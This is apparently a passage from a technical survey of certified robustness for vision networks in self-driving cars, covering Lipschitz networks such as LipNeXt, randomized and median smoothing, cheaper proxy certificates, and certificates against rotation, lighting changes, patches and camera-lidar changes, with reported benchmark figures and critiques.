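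*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) limits the sensitivity of a whole block of layers with a single matrix inequality, which leaves the individual layers freer. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3–13% over SLL, an earlier kind of 1-Lipschitz layer, but the tests used 121 tabular datasets, so it is unclear how much the method would help with camera images.

### LipNeXt

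Networks of this kind have mostly been small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a 1-Lipschitz image classifier to two billion parameters.

Their training method updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a matrix that is very nearly a small rotation. Computing an exact rotation with a matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but for a small update A, the first three terms of the exponential's series, I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. The errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

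The second change is in how the network combines neighbouring pixels. Most image networks use convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels instead of using ReLUs.

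On CIFAR-10, without additional training images, Hu and colleagues give these figures (the radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255):

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
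| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LipNeXt certifies the most images at the two smaller radii, but AOL and SLL certify more at 0.42, with much lower clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at 0.28 and 0.42, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. Adding artificial images from a diffusion model to the training data helps a great deal. With them, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at 0.42. The BRO layers from BRONet, also trained with generated images, reach 54.5% at that radius with only 68 million parameters, so most of the improvement at 0.42 seems to come from the data.

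ImageNet is the harder test. The researchers trained separate networks for the two radii, so each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Trained for radius 0.14 | Trained for radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
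| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt leads by 8 percentage points, but it has about 40 times as many parameters as the other network. At 0.14, it certifies only half a point more than the version of BRONet trained with generated images, though LipNeXt was trained without them in this comparison. The stronger evidence for the design is that accuracy keeps rising with size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

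### What the guarantee costs

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. Hu and colleagues object that its certificates hold only with high probability and that each one requires running the network thousands to tens of thousands of times. They say the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, but consider even that too high for security-critical uses. At a rate of 0.1%, a system certifying thirty camera frames a second would issue about a hundred false certificates an hour, though a false certificate does harm only if someone is attacking.

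They do not compare certified accuracies, on which smoothing does better. The smoothed ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019 has higher clean and certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, even though its predictions are certified to a radius of 0.5 and LipNeXt's only to 0.14.

LipNeXt's radii are also small in absolute terms. Even a radius of 1.0 is about a twelfth of the largest ℓ2 norm a perturbation can have within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

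The guarantee is deterministic only if the designer's value of L is correct. Many programs estimate spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the norm of each of 32 layers is 2% above its estimate, the true L could be almost twice the assumed value. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable faults in the code of GloRo, an earlier method. One network received certificates of radius 1.58 for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within that distance often succeeded. They raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose training uses low-precision arithmetic to save time. A designer can reduce this risk by computing an upper bound on each norm after training and using the product of these bounds as L.

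### A bound for every frame

These networks have a clear advantage in speed. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with a network that labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but the attacker has one budget, ε, for all of them. To limit how many pixels the attacker could change, the method adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, and stops when the sum would exceed ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.10, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30, and the budget is 0.17. The attacker might be able to change any one of the first three, but not two together, because even for the two smallest radii, 0.10² + 0.15² is more than 0.17².

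At that budget, the 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed that 77.3% of pixels would keep a correct label. Smoothing guaranteed 38.9% with 60 noisy copies of each image and 84.8% with 120. The Lipschitz certificate took about 0.1 seconds per image and smoothing took about a minute, both on a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 10 metres per second travels one metre in 0.1 seconds and 600 metres in a minute. Even 0.1 seconds per image is too slow for thirty frames a second, so a car would need a smaller network or have to skip frames.

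A controller needs usable information from every frame, including those with small margins. The Lipschitz inequality provides it even when the label has no certificate at the required budget. If the received image is within ε of the clean one, the label that the network would have given the clean image has a score within √2 Lε of the highest. Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.5, and the scores are 1.0 for "heavy rain", 0.8 for "light rain", 0.4 for "snow" and 0.1 for "sunny". The cut-off of 1.0 − 0.71 = 0.29 rules out only "sunny". If the network classifies the clean image correctly, a controller that prepares for 20,000 to 80,000 newtons per radian covers the actual road, though it has to drive as if there might be snow. A regressor gives the controller an interval of Lε on either side of the estimate on every frame, so the controller can treat the attack as a sensor error of known maximum size.

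## Averaging predictions over random noise

A network has a useful Lipschitz constant only if the whole network is designed to have one. Randomized smoothing works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs. A program adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

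The program adds independent noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the original, or base, network f is most likely to give to the input x plus noise. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, while the certified radii it gives are below 1.

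Let pA be the probability of the most likely label under noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ(1) = 84.1% and Φ⁻¹(84.1%) = 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 90% and pB = 8%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.41) = 0.67. The guarantee covers the vote, not the base network, so a car that relies on it has to use the label that won the vote.

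### The worst network that fits the votes

Suppose "snow" and "sunny" are the only labels, σ is 0.5, and the base network returns "snow" for 90% of the noisy copies of an image x. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, every noisy copy also shifts by δ. The theorem assumes nothing about the network except the 90%, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the network that fits this figure and loses the most "snow" predictions after the shift.

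The worst network returns "snow" for images that are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one. At any point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a is positive. This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. So the worst network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns "snow" for everything on the side where the ratio is lower. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

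The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along δ, the original cloud is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 90% of it to lie on the near side, the boundary has to be Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the boundary is 0.34 from the new centre, or 0.68 standard deviations, and "snow" keeps 75% of the votes. It keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the image by 0.64, which is the certified radius. In general, the label's share of the votes after the move is at least

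Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With more than two labels, in the worst case the runner-up's region also lies on the far side, in the direction the cloud moves. The runner-up's share can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the top label's lowest possible share and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R.

No method can certify a larger radius from these votes alone, because a network with flat boundaries would produce the same votes but change its label just beyond R. For a linear classifier, the radius is exact. In the earlier example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, suppose an input has a score of 10. Noise with σ = 1 gives the score a standard deviation of 5, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(2), and the radius is 2, the true distance to the boundary. A deep network's boundaries are usually curved, and its smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R.

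The theorem also has a form similar to the Lipschitz bounds. If p is a label's share of the votes, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The noise sets this limit, however sensitive the base network is.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the base network on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and choose the most common label.
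2. Run it on a larger set of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true probability. The bound is too high with probability at most α, for which they use 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The label in step 1 may have won partly by luck, so counting the same votes again would inflate its estimated probability. In step 4, the program assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which can only make the radius smaller.

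Suppose σ is 0.25 and "snow" gets 940 of 1,000 votes. The lower bound on its probability is 91.3%, which gives a radius of 0.34. If the true probability were known to be 94%, the radius would be 0.39.

The value of α is the largest probability, over the random noise, that the program issues too large a radius for any one image.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the program can't conclude that pA is 100%. The lower bound is α^(1/n), so the radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the caps are:

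| Noisy copies | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the cap by only about half. Certifying a radius of 4σ, or 1.0 in this example, takes about 218,000 samples.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. Using 100, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture and classified 65% of them correctly. The program abstains if the two leading labels are too close to tell apart. At α = 0.001, it returns a label for a 70–30 vote but not for a 60–40 vote. On ordinary pictures at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with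 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the winner, but it may reduce the majority to 51–49, which is too small for the program to detect. A controller therefore needs a safe response for frames without a label.

### Medians for regressors

A regressor may return a different number for every noisy copy, so a majority vote won't work. The obvious substitute is the mean, but *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why its guarantee is weak. The guarantee depends on the mean and the range of values the network could return, but not on how closely the actual outputs agree. Suppose a stiffness estimate can lie anywhere from 20,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian and the mean is 70,000. For a budget of ε = σ, the guaranteed interval runs from about 36,000 to 104,000, even if every output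 was within 100 of the mean.

Median smoothing returns the median of the outputs instead. If the received image is within ε of the clean one, the median for the clean image is guaranteed to lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs for the received image. The q quantile is the value that a fraction q of the outputs fall below.

The proof turns the regressor into a classifier that labels each output "low" if it is at most t and "high" otherwise, where t is the upper quantile of the outputs at the received image. If ε = σ, this is the 84.1% quantile, so "low" gets 84.1% of the votes at the received image. The clean image is at most σ away, so "low" gets at least Φ(1 − 1) = 50% of the votes there. At least half of the outputs for the clean image are therefore at most t, so their median is too. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

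The program has to estimate these quantiles from a sample. For each end of the interval, it chooses a sampled output that lies beyond the true quantile with high probability. With 1,000 outputs sorted from lowest to highest and ε = σ, the natural estimate of the upper quantile would be the 841st, but the program uses about the 877th to allow for sampling error. At the lower end, it uses about the 124th. If the outputs are roughly normal around 30,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000, the interval is about 25,400 to 34,600. With unlimited samples, it would be 26,000 to 34,000.

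As the budget grows relative to the noise, the quantiles move far into the tails. The last column gives the smallest sample that provides any limit at all, with a failure probability of 0.001 at each end:

| ε/σ | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Fewest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 40 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 301 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 99.997% | about 218,000 |

In the last row, only about 3 outputs in 100,000 lie above the upper quantile. The sample must include at least one of them, because otherwise even its largest output is too low to serve as the limit. The probability of missing them all is about 0.99997 raised to the power of the number of samples, and it falls below 0.001 only after some 218,000 samples. A valid interval has no upper limit if the sample is smaller than that. At the minimum size, the limit is the largest output in the sample, so a single extreme estimate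 can determine what the controller has to prepare for.

Like the Lipschitz interval, this one limits only the attacker's effect and not the regressor's error on the clean image.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, which return the corners of a box around each object. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.36. Their main measure was average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. Smoothing lowered it from about 49% to 32% on clean images, and the certified average precision was only about 4%. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, so the bound is probably very loose. Smoothing a detector is difficult partly because it may return a different number of boxes, in a different order, for each noisy copy. The program therefore has to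 match boxes across copies before it can take a median, a step that a regressor with a single output doesn't need.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed budget, raising σ lowers ε/σ, which brings the quantiles closer to the median and lets a classifier certify the budget with a smaller majority, but the added noise also hides detail in the image. Of the two ImageNet networks from Cohen and colleagues described earlier, the one for small radii used σ = 0.25 and the one for large radii used σ = 1.0. A third, with σ = 0.5, classified 57% of clean pictures correctly, which was between the other two. It certified 37% of pictures at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at a radius of 2.0, the best of the three at both. A designer should therefore choose σ for the budget the car has to withstand, because doing better at one radius usually means doing worse at another.

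The base network also has to classify noisy images accurately. An ordinary network isn't trained on such images, and its predictions on them are often nearly useless, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ. Higher resolution helps because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the network can reduce the noise by, in effect, averaging them. For example, shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels across by averaging each block of 16 pixels into one divides the standard deviation of the noise by four.

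For a given ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ guarantee weakens as image resolution increases. An attacker who may change each of d pixel values by up to r can make a change with an ℓ2 norm of r√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of 0.33/255 per pixel value, less than one step of brightness. Covering the common budget of 8/255 would require noise with σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, even with 100,000 samples and a unanimous vote.

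A different kind of noise is unlikely to solve this. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues cite three theoretical results showing that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. They instead try to reduce the number of pixels that matter. The first step uses a noisy copy of the image to produce a mask, which keeps the parts relevant to the task and darkens the rest. The second step adds new noise to the masked image. An ℓ∞ attacker can no longer use the darkened pixels, so less noise is enough. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, the second step needs only half the standard deviation for the same guarantee. The proof accounts for the information the first step reveals. On ImageNet, however, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. The method also gives no advantage against an ℓ2 attacker, who can concentrate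 the whole budget on the pixels that the mask keeps.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base network, so denoised smoothing can place a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the two together as the base network. The certificate is valid however well the denoiser works, but a poor denoiser makes the votes less consistent, which shrinks the radius. In Chiang and colleagues' tests, removing the denoiser lowered the detector's average precision on clean images from 32% to 9%.

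Diffusion models are well suited to the task. They generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, so their training consists of removing Gaussian noise. Carlini and colleagues used a single such step as the denoiser and passed the result to an existing classifier without retraining either. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report figures for this method on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture and a failure probability of 0.001. The first two rows of the table use one noise level for all pictures, and the last two choose between the levels for each picture:

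| Method | σ | Correct at radius 0 | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

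At a radius of 1.0, the denoiser with σ = 0.5 certifies 52.4% of the pictures. Smoothing reached 37% in 2019, and the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, although its guarantee is deterministic. The denoiser's share drops to zero at a radius of 2.0 because of the sample cap, since 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.6. The method requires a lot of computation for a car, because each noisy copy has to pass through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

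### Noise that varies with the image

Some images keep their label under heavy noise and others don't, so some methods choose σ separately for each image. An attacker may then be able to influence the choice. Suppose the program chooses σ = 0.5 for the clean image but 1.0 for the perturbed one. The theorem doesn't apply, because it compares votes under the same noise. Lyu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods relied on it anyway, so their certificates were not valid.

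Sun and colleagues close the gap by certifying the choice of noise too. One smoothed classifier chooses σ for the image from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which that choice can't change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if the choice of σ has a certified radius of 0.9 and the label has one of 0.6, the prediction is certified to 0.6. Either step can fail through unlucky sampling, so Sun and colleagues give each step half of the allowed failure probability, which keeps the total within 0.001 even if the failures are related.

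Like ordinary smoothing, this gives a proof for each image. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The practical gain is less clear. Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale, an earlier method with varying noise, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Yet at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels certifies more pictures than Dual Randomized Smoothing, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifier but not the fixed-noise one. Varying the noise makes sense if a single system must perform reasonably at both small and large radii. On these figures, a car designer who has already settled on a radius would do better with one well-chosen σ.

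### Cheaper certificates, and what they guarantee

Running a network thousands of times per frame is the main obstacle to using smoothing in a car. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once, instead of on many noisy copies, and measures how its internal signals would respond to very small changes in the pixels. It assumes that the response stays proportional under the full noise, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the scores. A standard approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a distribution over label probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution), which is very fast to sample. The method draws 100,000 samples, counts how often each label comes first and puts a lower confidence bound into the usual formula for the radius. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer,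 the time per image for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The confidence bound accounts for sampling error under the approximate distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the Laplace bridge is accurate when the scores vary little, but their error bound contains an unspecified constant, leaves out the error from assuming the network is linear, and isn't used to compute the radius. The linearity assumption is doubtful at these noise levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, and a network is rarely close to linear over such a distance.

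The paper's own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the top label to have a probability of at least 84.1% under noise. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing could confirm this for the correct label on only 0.8% of the test images, while the new method reported it for 81.1%. Sampling error can't account for a gap of 80 points. If both figures come from the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, most of the reported radii are false for that network's smoothed classifier. A controller shouldn't treat the method's output as a certificate.

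Voracek's method saves less time but keeps the proof. It uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the program checks them, so the program can stop sampling as soon as the votes are decisive. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with noise, this cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 and lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 only from 41.4% to 40.9%.

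Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. Their proxy certificate approves a prediction if the network gives its top label a high enough score on a single noisy copy of the input. To set the threshold, they run ordinary smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only the images that smoothing fails to certify could lead the proxy to approve a prediction that an attacker has changed, so they choose the lowest threshold at which it approves few enough of these images.

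To allow for attacks, the limit on such approvals is set below the target. For a target of 5% and a perturbation of size r, their share of the whole calibration set has to stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The last limit is too small to verify with a few hundred images, and the standard version of the method gives no result at that radius.

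On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5, the proxy approved 56% of predictions and ordinary smoothing certified 70%. Counting only correct predictions, the figures were 49% and 56%. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network, 50 of them to choose the label by a vote, while smoothing needed 2,000. The gap widens with the radius, and at 0.5 the proxy approved correct predictions for 28% of images, compared with 48% for smoothing. The program can also use ordinary smoothing when the proxy does not approve a prediction. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approves 72% of predictions with an average of 829 runs, but those approved by the proxy still have only the weaker guarantee.

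That guarantee limits false approvals to 5% of inputs on average over many images, possible calibration sets and the random noise, but it doesn't cover any particular image or kind of image. If snowy frames make up 5% of a car's driving, the proxy could approve a false label on every attacked snowy frame and still meet the target. The calibration images also have to come from the same distribution as the clean images in use, so a threshold set in summer has no guarantee once it snows. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large data sets or deciding when to run the computationally intensive certificate.

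## Certificates for physical changes to the scene and the sensors

A limit on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance is a suitable model for an attacker who has broken into a car's computer and can edit every pixel of the camera image. An attacker who can only alter the road scene, for example with a sticker or a lamp, can easily make changes that are very large by these measures but can't make most of the small ones.

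Suppose a white lane marking runs from top to bottom of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and is 0.5 brighter than the asphalt. If the camera moves so that the picture shifts by one pixel, one column turns from white to grey and another from grey to white. That changes 2 × 224 × 3 = 1,344 values by 0.5 each, which is an ℓ2 norm of 18. A 32 by 32 pixel sticker, about 2% of the picture, has a norm of 28 if it changes every value it covers by 0.5. Both norms are well above the certified radii in the previous sections, which rarely exceed 2. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also fits physical changes poorly, because it allows a separately chosen change to each of 150,528 values, including those in the sky, and nobody can paint such a pattern onto a scene that the camera sees from a new position thirty times a second.

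Certificates also transfer poorly from one norm to another. Under a formula from Cullen and colleagues, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03. Some researchers therefore describe what the attacker can do to the scene instead of measuring changes to pixels.

### Changing the angle or the light

A rotation moves almost every pixel, but it depends on a single number, the angle. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of structure to certify predictions over a whole range of angles or brightness levels. Where possible, it applies randomized smoothing to the number that describes the change instead of to the pixels.

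For brightness, the program adds a random amount to each copy of the image, the same for every pixel in that copy, and takes a vote on the label. Brightening by 0.2 and then by 0.1 is the same as brightening by 0.3, so an attacker's change only shifts the centre of the noise, and the usual proof applies in one dimension. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the top label gets 95% of the votes, the label is safe up to a change of 0.3 × 1.64 = 0.49, almost half the range from black to white. Over the whole image, that change has an ℓ2 norm of about 190. The proof treats brightening as plain addition, but a real camera can't record anything brighter than white. Once glare saturates part of the picture, brightness changes no longer combine by addition, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

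Blurs add up in the same way, but an attacker can only add blur. Exponential noise suits this case because it is never negative. When the winning class has 95% of the votes, exponential noise gives a certified radius of 2.3 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 1.6 for Gaussian noise.

Rotation is harder because the program has to estimate new pixel values from their neighbours, so two turns of 15° give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30°. Li and colleagues return to ordinary pixel noise here and work on a grid of angles:

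1. Smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius around the rotated picture at each grid angle. Call the smallest of these R.
2. A separate calculation bounds M, the largest distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest grid angle.
3. If M is smaller than R, the label holds at every angle.

To bound M, the method measures distances on a second, finer grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the angles between grid points. This takes under two seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with 556 grid angles, because it never runs the network. The smoothing takes longer because it uses up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle.

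They tested the method on 500 ImageNet pictures. The attacks in the last two columns searched for the worst setting within each range:

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

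The gain from smoothing is very large for changes in lighting. For rotation, the smoothed network does no better under attack than the ordinary one, and for scaling it does worse. The proof also adds less for rotation and scaling than for pixel perturbations. An attack has only one parameter to search, the angle or the scale, and can do so in very fine steps, so the ordinary network's measured accuracy is probably close to its true worst case.

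Attackers can combine changes, and separate certificates for each change don't cover the combination. Li and colleagues therefore also certified a rotation of up to 30° together with a brightness change of up to 20% and a small pixel perturbation (ℓ2 norm 0.05). Certified accuracy was 26.6%, not much lower than for rotation alone.

### Covering part of the image

A sticker can contain any pattern, so there is no parameter such as angle or brightness to smooth over. But it covers only a small region, and a program can hide that region. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls every pixel in one square patch anywhere in the picture, and that the defender knows an upper limit on the patch's size.

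The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries masks in many positions. For a patch of 32 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, six positions along each side are enough if the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at most 33 pixels apart. Any such patch then lies entirely under at least one of the 36 masks. The program proceeds in two rounds:

1. It runs the network on the 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
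2. If they disagree, it takes each picture with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results agree with the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

The guarantee requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose the true label is "snow" and a patch makes the network return "sunny" on most of the masked pictures. At least one first mask hides the patch completely, so the network returns "snow" for that picture and the first-round labels aren't unanimous. That picture also gives "snow" under every second mask, so "snow" passes the second round. A wrong minority label can't pass, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the network then returns "snow". The program therefore returns "snow" whatever the patch contains.

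On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, this defence classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified 62.1%. Without the defence, the same network classified 84.8% of clean pictures correctly. The best earlier defence certified 26.0%. Each prediction took 0.67 seconds. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds and certified 44.3%, but it is still too slow to process every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

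Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test images, because their check compares each prediction with the true label. Their figure of 62.1% is an estimate of how often the defence, once deployed, would withstand the worst patch. A car using the defence would have no certificate for any individual frame from its camera.

A patch limit in pixels is also awkward for a moving car, because a 32-pixel-wide sticker on a road sign 20 metres away becomes 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch exceeds the designer's limit, and a larger limit lowers certified accuracy, which is 46.1% at 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 pixels. Masking probably suits friction estimation better than sign recognition, since the road surface fills much of the frame, while a mask can hide a distant sign completely.

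### Letting a generative model define the changes

A designer can train a generative model G to reproduce changes such as fog, dusk and water on the lens, which are neither simple transformations nor small patches. G takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a version of x under other conditions. The perturbation set is every image G(x, z) with z inside a chosen bound. Since G is a network, a verifier can treat G and the classifier as one network with z as its input. If z has only a few entries, the verifier can split their ranges directly, as it does for small control networks.

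Such a proof covers only the images that G can produce. If every foggy picture in its training data was taken by day, G may be unable to produce headlights in fog, and the certificate then doesn't cover them. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, remarked that no generative adversarial network, then the leading type of image generator, could capture the variety of ImageNet. Generators have improved greatly since, but one that produces realistic pictures may still be unable to produce every picture a camera might take.

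The argument used for rotation could, in principle, close the gap between generated and real fog. If every real foggy image lies within an ℓ2 distance M of a generated one, and every generated image has a certified radius above M, the proof extends to real fog. For rotation, M follows from geometry, but for fog a designer can only measure it on the available photographs. M is also likely to exceed the certified radius, since misplacing one lane marking by a single pixel gives a distance of 18. Santa Cruz and colleagues avoided this problem only because they could calculate the image of their flat sign exactly.

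### A camera and a lidar together

Turning a vehicle changes the sensor data in ways that rotating a picture of it does not. When the car ahead changes lanes, the camera captures more of its side, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, records a different cloud of points. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Chu and colleagues present what they describe as the first certificates for detectors that combine camera and lidar data. The attacker they consider may turn the car ahead by up to 30° either way, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away.

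The method extends median smoothing. Pixel values and lidar coordinates are different quantities, so it allows a separate noise level for each, σx for the image and σp for the points. (This is what "anisotropic" noise means here.) A change that moves the image by Mx and the point cloud by Mp counts as a shift of

√((Mx/σx)² + (Mp/σp)²)

standard deviations. With both noise levels at 0.25, moves of 0.20 and 0.15 make a shift of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The detector's median confidence then can't fall below the 15.9% quantile of its noisy outputs. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues set the two noise levels equal, so their results don't show how much separate levels help.

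No formula gives the sensor readings for a turned car, so the CARLA driving simulator generates them at steps of 0.1°. With 600 steps and 1,000 noisy copies at each, one scene requires 600,000 runs of the detector. The certificate uses the worst result on this grid and allows for the largest change within a step. This relies on the assumption that, in a small enough step, the distortion is greatest at the ends. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally but didn't prove it, so the certificate is weaker than the one for rotated pictures in *TSS*, which uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the change between sampled angles.

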